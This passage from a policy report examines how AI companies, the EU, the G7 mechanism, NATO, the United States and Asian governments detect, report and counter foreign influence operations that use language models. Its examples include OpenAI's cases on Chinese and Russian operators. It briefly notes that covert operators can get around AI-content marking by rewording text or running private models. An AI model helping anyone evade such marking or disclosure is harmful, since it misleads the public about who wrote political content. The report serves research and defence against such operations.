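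OpenAI said it published its findings to help other companies, governments and the public recognize such attempts. It considered the campaign significant because it showed Chinese operators testing arguments against an industry that matters to American power, but did not claim that public opinion had shifted. Ben Nimmo told reporters, "This was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate." OpenAI also cited a precedent from 2022, when the Spamouflage network attacked Lynas, an Australian mining company, over a rare earths plant planned in Texas, and then two other companies that might have reduced the world's dependence on Chinese minerals.

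The objection gives little reason to doubt the facts, since a company that wanted to smear its opponents would be unlikely to stress that the campaign had failed or that the debate already existed. It gives more reason to question how OpenAI selects and presents cases. OpenAI had put the campaign against Japan's prime minister in a report with several unrelated cases, but gave two ineffective campaigns about American technology a report of their own. It may have had good reasons, but without a list of the cases it left out, nobody can check whether it would have given equal prominence to an equally ineffective campaign in favor of data centers.

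OpenAI was also the target of the second campaign in the report. A group of X accounts falsely claimed that hackers had obtained their ChatGPT data. OpenAI linked these accounts to the "Tech and Tariffs" users because accounts from the two groups had reposted one another and quoted the same tweet within hours. The accounts were all new and had few or no followers, and X had suspended them independently. This makes the link plausible, but OpenAI was judging an attack on its own reputation. It rated this campaign Category One but did not rate the data center campaign, saying only that it had found no meaningful spread.

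A company could address readers' doubts about its motives by adopting a rule in advance, such as reporting every foreign operation within six months of confirming it and letting an outside reviewer see any cases it holds back.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some reporting but was not designed to address propaganda. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A Telegram channel with 1,755 subscribers, like the one in the "Helgoland Bite" case, would hardly qualify. Companies also have no duty to tell the public about the incidents they report.

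A voluntary code of practice under the Act goes a little further by listing the harmful manipulation of large populations among the risks that these developers should assess. That assessment covers what a model could do, not who has used it.

The Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Anyone who professionally publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Covert operators will ignore the duty to disclose, and they can avoid the marking by rewording the text or using a private model.

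The Digital Services Act covers the online services where propaganda appears. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their services could harm elections and public debate, including through fake accounts, and reduce those risks. They must also pay for independent audits, publish the results and give approved researchers access to data. The AI companies' reports lack these outside checks. But the law applies to a chatbot only if its provider counts as running a platform or search engine, and it does not require anyone to publish a report on each operation. Neither law obliges a company to warn Taiwan or Japan about a campaign aimed at their citizens.

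### Shared standards

Investigators already have some of the tools for a common reporting format. DISARM is an open catalogue of manipulation techniques, and STIX is a data format that cybersecurity teams use to exchange information about attackers. EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, uses both to describe foreign operations. In 2025, the OECD proposed a common format for reporting AI incidents, but it focuses on harm, and most influence operations that use a language model have caused no measurable harm.

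A common format would make cases easier to compare, but it wouldn't supply the missing totals. For that, companies would have to publish how many accounts they investigated and banned for influence operations, broken down by output language and target country. South Korean researchers would learn more from a row for Korean, even one containing a zero, than they can now.

Companies have reasons not to publish more detail. Operators can learn from detailed lists which accounts to abandon, and exact counts for a small language could tip off the few people involved. Totals can also mislead, because the company that searches hardest will find the most cases and may appear to have the worst problem. Companies would therefore need to publish how much they searched along with the number of cases, for example how many accounts their staff reviewed in each language.

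## How do allied governments and companies work together?

Allied governments and companies mostly cooperate by sharing tips, training one another's analysts and publishing joint statements. A tip can lead a platform to remove fake accounts within a day, but tips often reach people who can't act on them or aren't required to. In 2025 the United States closed or cut the offices that had done much of this work for the federal government. Taiwan, one of the main targets, is not a member of the formal alliances.

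### Two tips

OpenAI followed a lead from Meta to the ChatGPT account behind articles by Dr Manuel Godsin, an invented author. The account's user also wrote posts for Facebook Pages that posed as African news outlets. One article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said would antagonize Donald Trump's team. OpenAI named the operation "No Bell" after this proposal.

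This part of the exchange worked, because OpenAI banned the account and Meta banned the Pages, a few of which listed managers in Russia and Ukraine. OpenAI gives no dates for the lead or the bans, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the companies acted.

The operation's main success was placing articles on African news sites, which neither company controls, and OpenAI does not say whether anyone warned the editors. A saved copy shows that one article was on a Ghanaian site by December 11, 2025, at least seven weeks before OpenAI published its report. Three articles accused the German arms maker Rheinmetall of using a South African subsidiary to get around export controls, and another accused a British charity of stirring up protests in South Africa. Germany and Britain therefore had reason to want a warning. Google did too, because the user had also experimented with its Gemini model, but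 OpenAI mentions no contact with any of the three.

In Taiwan, officials identified nearly 2,700 suspicious Threads accounts over several weeks and gave Meta the list. By November 20, eight days before the vote, Meta had removed the accounts, AsiaOne reported. Neither side published the list, so researchers could not use it to look for related accounts on other platforms or settle the dispute over what the accounts had posted. There is also no public sign that the list reached OpenAI or any other AI provider, which could have searched its records for the posts.

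### How quickly platforms act

Alliance4Europe, which coordinates civil society responses to foreign influence operations, argues in *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026) that Europeans already detect these operations well enough but platforms react too slowly. The paper gives figures from several elections.

| Election | What the platforms faced | What they did |
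|---|---|---|
| Poland, 2025 | 279 fake X accounts run by Doppelganger | X had suspended four of them after a month |
| Hungary, 2026 | Posts and ads that people had reported | Meta took down 73%, many of them within a day, while Google left up all 15 copies of one ad |
| Sweden, 2026 | Operation Overload's fake news videos | X removed them after six days, when views had already peaked; Bluesky now removes the operation's posts before they gain visibility |
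| Sweden, 2026 | 8,505 fake X accounts in a network for hire, run mainly from Benin and Nigeria | X has acted on fewer than 1% |

The fairest comparison is between X and Bluesky in Sweden, because both faced the same operation, although X has far more posts to search. The other rows count different things, and platforms may have had good reasons not to act on some reported items. Alliance4Europe also has an interest in showing that reactions are slow, because it wants Britain to connect its planned center to the response network Alliance4Europe promotes.

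### What European bodies can do

The EU set up its Rapid Alert System in 2019 so that member states and EU institutions could warn one another about foreign propaganda and agree on a response. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, runs it. In its review of 2025, EEAS (2026) describes workshops and training for the system's analysts, but no alerts. The review covers only highlights, and governments may keep alerts private, so outsiders can't judge whether the system has ever stopped an operation in time.

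EEAS has made more progress on attribution. In 2025 it published a technical report with VIGINUM and the British Foreign Office on African Initiative, a Russian news agency that operates in Africa. EEAS and VIGINUM also agreed to describe operations in the same way, by grouping behavior, tools and resources that seem to come from one actor, even if nobody knows who that is. This is useful because the same network often has several names. Operation Overload, for example, is also called Matryoshka.

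VIGINUM can investigate and publish, but it cannot remove anything. During France's local elections in March 2026 it flagged four foreign incidents, and its partners blocked nearly 200 accounts, according to Alliance4Europe. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency may look only at the behavior of foreign actors. These limits help keep governments from policing citizens' opinions, but they also mean that others must act on what the agencies find. Britain announced a National Centre for Information Defence in September 2026. Two months later the government had not defined what the centre would do, and people online were already calling it a "Ministry of Truth".

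The European Commission presented a plan called the European Democracy Shield in November 2025. The plan's main new body, the European Centre for Democratic Resilience, began work in February 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU takes aim at disinformation as new network bridges research and policy* (2026), the center is preparing an EU blueprint for countering foreign manipulation and a handbook for elections. It has also invited countries that hope to join the EU, including Moldova and Ukraine, to take part in crisis exercises and joint work on detection methods (The Brussels Times, *EU ramps up democratic resilience drive, extending it to candidate nations*, 2026).

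Outside groups have until January 17, 2027 to apply to join the center's platform for researchers, fact-checkers and civil society (European Commission, *The Centre opens a call for independent stakeholders*, 2026). The Commission expects the platform to start work in spring 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils new push against disinformation through democratic resilience platform*, 2026). France elects a president that spring, and Alliance4Europe says Operation Overload is already targeting the race, so the platform will probably start too late to help much.

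Some critics worry about who will control the center. TEPSA's *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience* (2026), from a network of European policy institutes, separates practical complaints about the plan from attacks by opponents of liberal democracy, and warns that such opponents could take over the plan for their own ends. The concern is reasonable, since a government could use an office that helps define foreign manipulation to discredit its critics. Outside pressure is a problem too. European Partnership for Democracy's *Civil society calls on the European Parliament to condemn pressures on #Disinfo2026* (October 2026) asked the Parliament for a resolution urging EU institutions to resist undue pressure from foreign actors.

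### Sanctions

The EU can also punish the people behind an operation. In 2025 it widened its sanctions on Russia's "destabilising activities" to cover digital and communications infrastructure as well as individuals, and allowed itself to suspend the broadcasting licences of Russian state outlets. Sanctions on infrastructure could hurt an operation like CopyCop more than a ban from ChatGPT, because the network runs its own model but still needs servers and domain names. Sanctions seem to do less against people in Moscow such as Dougan, who received a medal.

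Governments also have to identify a target before they can impose sanctions. EEAS attributed 29% of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025 to Russia and 6% to China, but did not attribute the remaining 65% to any state. To address this, it proposes putting pressure on the intermediaries and service providers that operations depend on. A hosting company is usually easier to identify than the client behind a campaign, but it may not know what its customers are doing.

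### The G7 mechanism and NATO

The G7 countries created the Rapid Response Mechanism (RRM) in 2018 to share information about foreign threats and respond together. Canada chairs it. Its members are the G7 countries, including the United States and Japan, and the EU, according to G7 RRM's *G7 Rapid Response Mechanism Annual Report 2025*. Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Sweden and NATO are associates. Poland joined in February 2026, according to Global Affairs Canada's *G7 Rapid Response Mechanism Announcement on Polish Accession* (2026).

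The mechanism issued three joint statements in 2025. The first, published on January 17, three days before Donald Trump returned to office, was about a Russian influence campaign by RT and the Social Design Agency, the company behind Doppelganger. The other two were about repression across borders, one on Hong Kong's arrest warrants for critics abroad and one on Iranian plots to kill, kidnap and harass opponents. American policy may explain the change of subject, but Canada had also made such repression a priority for its year as G7 president. Alongside the Iran statement, Global Affairs Canada's *Rapid Response Mechanism Canada* lists a backgrounder on hackers linked to Iran who published journalists' personal information and used AI chatbots to spread the leaks.

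The mechanism's most practical project was monitoring Moldova's election of September 28, 2025, the first time its members had jointly watched an operation in real time. G7 RRM's *G7 Rapid Response Mechanism Report* describes more than 450 pieces of content that the participants linked to Russian operations with high confidence. On September 22, X removed a network of accounts run by Operation Undercut, which makes videos with AI voices and images, but the operators had a new network running within 24 hours. Undercut drew little engagement. Storm-1516 published less but reached far more people. One of its videos, which seemed to show people destroying opposition ballots, had at least five million views on X.

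The joint monitoring of Moldova's election was a good test of shared detection, but its results on removal were discouraging. Global Affairs Canada's public report, *G7 Rapid Response Mechanism (RRM) releases report on joint monitoring* (2026), is dated April 17, 2026, more than six months after Moldova voted. Moldovan officials had worked with the monitors and presumably learned the findings sooner.

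NATO contributes mainly analysts and training. It leads the mechanism's analytics group with Canada, and in October 2025 the two taught part of a week-long course for more than 30 analysts. NATO also exchanges analysis with the EEAS, and together they held what the EEAS calls the largest gathering so far of government analysts in the field. This work gives NATO no power over platforms or AI companies.

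### What the United States gave up

Until 2025, American agencies could combine intelligence, police powers and contacts with platforms, which no single EU body can do. In July 2024 the Justice Department seized two domain names and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm, whose operators had created personas with AI software called Meliorator. The FBI and agencies in Canada and the Netherlands published technical details of the software so that others could look for it. That October, the FBI, the intelligence director's office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) blamed Russia for a fake video of someone tearing up ballots for Trump in Pennsylvania, a day after it appeared.

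| Office | Its work | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert foreign campaigns and shared leads with platforms | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February |
| CISA's election staff | Helped states protect elections from hacking and false claims about voting | CISA put staff who had worked on disinformation on leave and stopped funding a center that shared warnings among election offices |
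| State Department's office on foreign information manipulation | Exposed propaganda abroad and worked with allies | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, in the intelligence director's office | Combined the findings of the spy agencies | Director Tulsi Gabbard announced in August that she would dissolve it and move its core work elsewhere |

The government's main reason was free speech. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order against federal "censorship" of Americans. Rubio said the State Department's office had spent millions of dollars silencing the people it was supposed to serve, and Gabbard's office said the previous administration had used the Foreign Malign Influence Center to justify suppressing political opponents. Bondi also cited more pressing priorities for the FBI.

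There was a real problem behind the complaint. The State Department office's predecessor had given a grant to the Global Disinformation Index, which published a list of American news sites, most of them conservative, that it considered risky for advertisers. During the 2020 election, CISA passed state officials' complaints about posts, including posts by Americans, to social media companies. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over the government's contacts with platforms without deciding whether officials had gone too far, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused the harm they complained of.

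Critics reply that the four offices mostly dealt with foreign governments, and that telling the public who made a video does not censor anyone. James Rubin, who had led the State Department's earlier office, called its closure a form of unilateral disarmament. The critics have the stronger argument on attribution. A rule against passing on complaints about Americans' posts would have ended the most disputed practice while still letting the FBI investigate Russian bot farms.

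None of the four offices appears to have reopened by December 2026, but the United States still cooperates with its allies. It co-led the G7 mechanism's group on cross-border repression in 2025, and its security services joined the Five Eyes warning about Chinese recruiters in June 2026. Cooperation on spying and intimidation has lasted better than cooperation on propaganda. When Senator Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on the data center debate in June 2026, the FBI's specialist unit had been closed for more than a year, and the best evidence came from OpenAI.

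### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan is the only Asian member of the G7 Rapid Response Mechanism, and South Korea has looser ties to it. The EU signed security and defense partnerships with both countries in November 2024, both covering foreign information manipulation. NATO agreed the same year to work on disinformation with Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. The United States signed similar agreements with Japan and South Korea in December 2023, but has since closed the State Department office that handled this work. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, also ran training in the Philippines in 2025.

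These agreements don't seem to have led to a joint attribution of any Chinese propaganda campaign against Japan, South Korea or the Philippines. The United States, Japan and South Korea did issue a joint statement on North Korean IT workers, but that was easier because North Korea is hostile to all three and the workers' wages breach international sanctions. A country that accuses China risks losing trade, and in South Korea the subject is also a partisan issue.

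Only about a dozen states recognize Taiwan, and China objects when an international body treats it as a country, so it can't take part in the G7 mechanism as an associate the way Australia does. Taiwan has also been outside Interpol, the international police organization, since 1984, so its police can't use Interpol's databases directly when a case leads abroad.

Taiwan, which most governments do not recognize, works with them through unofficial channels. It founded the Global Cooperation and Training Framework with the United States in 2015, and Japan later became a partner. The framework holds workshops, including some on disinformation, but it does not issue attributions. Germany's de facto embassy and Taiwan AI Labs reported together on the 641 coordinated accounts, and Vanderbilt's researchers worked with Doublethink Lab. Companies can also read a government's tips without recognizing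 it, as Meta's response showed.

The greatest harm to Taiwan is probably lost credibility. When Taiwan's government warns that China is attacking the ruling party, its opponents can dismiss the warning as campaigning. A joint statement by ten governments would be harder to dismiss. Taiwan therefore needs outside confirmation more than most democracies do, but has fewer ways to get it. Publishing the data behind its lists would help, because researchers anywhere could then check them without a diplomatic agreement.

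### What national laws can reach

Most foreign operators live outside the country they target, so national laws mainly reach residents who help them or who spread falsehoods on their own. Chew (2026) reports in *Tackling doubt and distrust* that Taiwan's police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation by November 16, 2026. Judicial authorities were investigating 145 of them, with 193 suspects, all Taiwanese. Kuo Shih-Chieh, deputy head of the National Police Agency, said it was hard to tell whether the material came from China because the people behind it used VPNs. Both main parties had complaints, and the campaign of Taipei's KMT mayor, Chiang Wan-an, went to the police over a fake film poster that showed him as a gunman eliminating his rivals.

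Taiwan's Anti-Infiltration Act, in force since January 2020, makes it a crime to campaign, donate or lobby on the instructions of a hostile foreign power or with its money, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The KMT objected that the wording was vague enough to threaten ordinary contact with China. Changes to the election laws in 2023 let candidates ask the police to examine a suspected deepfake. If the police confirm that it is fake, the candidate can ask the platform to remove or restrict it, and the platform has two days to do so.

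In 2022, Taiwan's government drafted a law on online platforms that would have let agencies ask courts to restrict illegal content and, while waiting for a ruling, attach warnings to it. The government shelved the draft after a public outcry over censorship.

Volunteers and charities do much of the daily fact-checking. The Taiwan FactCheck Center publishes corrections, and users of Cofacts can forward a suspicious message to a chatbot and get back volunteers' assessments. These groups can't remove posts, which answers most of the objection that fact-checking threatens free speech. Critics can still accuse them of bias in choosing which politicians' falsehoods to check, and Doublethink Lab is more open to that charge because of Puma Shen's past role there.

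South Korea has a stricter rule. Since January 2024 it has banned realistic AI-made audio, images and video in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. Outside that period, campaigners must label such material. The ban covers even labeled parody. It does not cover text, so it would not apply to comments that a language model wrote for Naver.

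Requiring commenters to identify themselves would deal with foreign accounts more directly, but South Korea's Constitutional Court has struck down such requirements, most recently in 2021 for election periods, because they restrict anonymous speech. In December 2025 the National Assembly passed a law allowing courts to award up to five times actual damages for harm caused by deliberately false information. Journalists' groups feared that politicians and companies would use the law against critical reporting.

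The EU puts more of its pressure on companies, mainly through the Digital Services Act's duties on platforms. Rules that took effect in October 2025 also ban foreign sponsors from paying for political advertising in the three months before a vote. Meta and Google called the rules unworkable and stopped carrying all political advertising in the EU. This took away a cheap way for small parties and campaign groups to reach voters, but had little effect on covert operators who post through fake accounts.

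In 2022 the European Federation of Journalists objected to the EU's ban on RT and Sputnik, arguing that shutting down media outlets was the wrong way to counter disinformation, but an EU court upheld the ban. In December 2025 the American government barred five Europeans from visiting the United States, including a former EU commissioner and the head of the Global Disinformation Index, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor.

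Romania went furthest in December 2024, when its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election. The far-right candidate Călin Georgescu had won that round after his TikTok account drew 98 million views in under three months. According to Alliance4Europe, Telegram groups had coached people to manipulate TikTok's recommendations in his favor. Intelligence documents pointed to a state actor, but the public saw little proof, and Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream party had paid for one of the campaigns that ended up helping him. US Vice President JD Vance cited the annulment as evidence that Europe was retreating from democracy.

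Alliance4Europe answers such objections by proposing action against fake accounts, cloned websites and paid amplification, whatever opinion they promote. This approach would not target lawful opinions, and it would have justified action against the Romanian accounts without canceling the vote. Some risk to lawful speech remains, because dissidents also use false names and party volunteers also post in coordinated groups. Platforms that remove accounts for such behavior therefore need to let the owners appeal.
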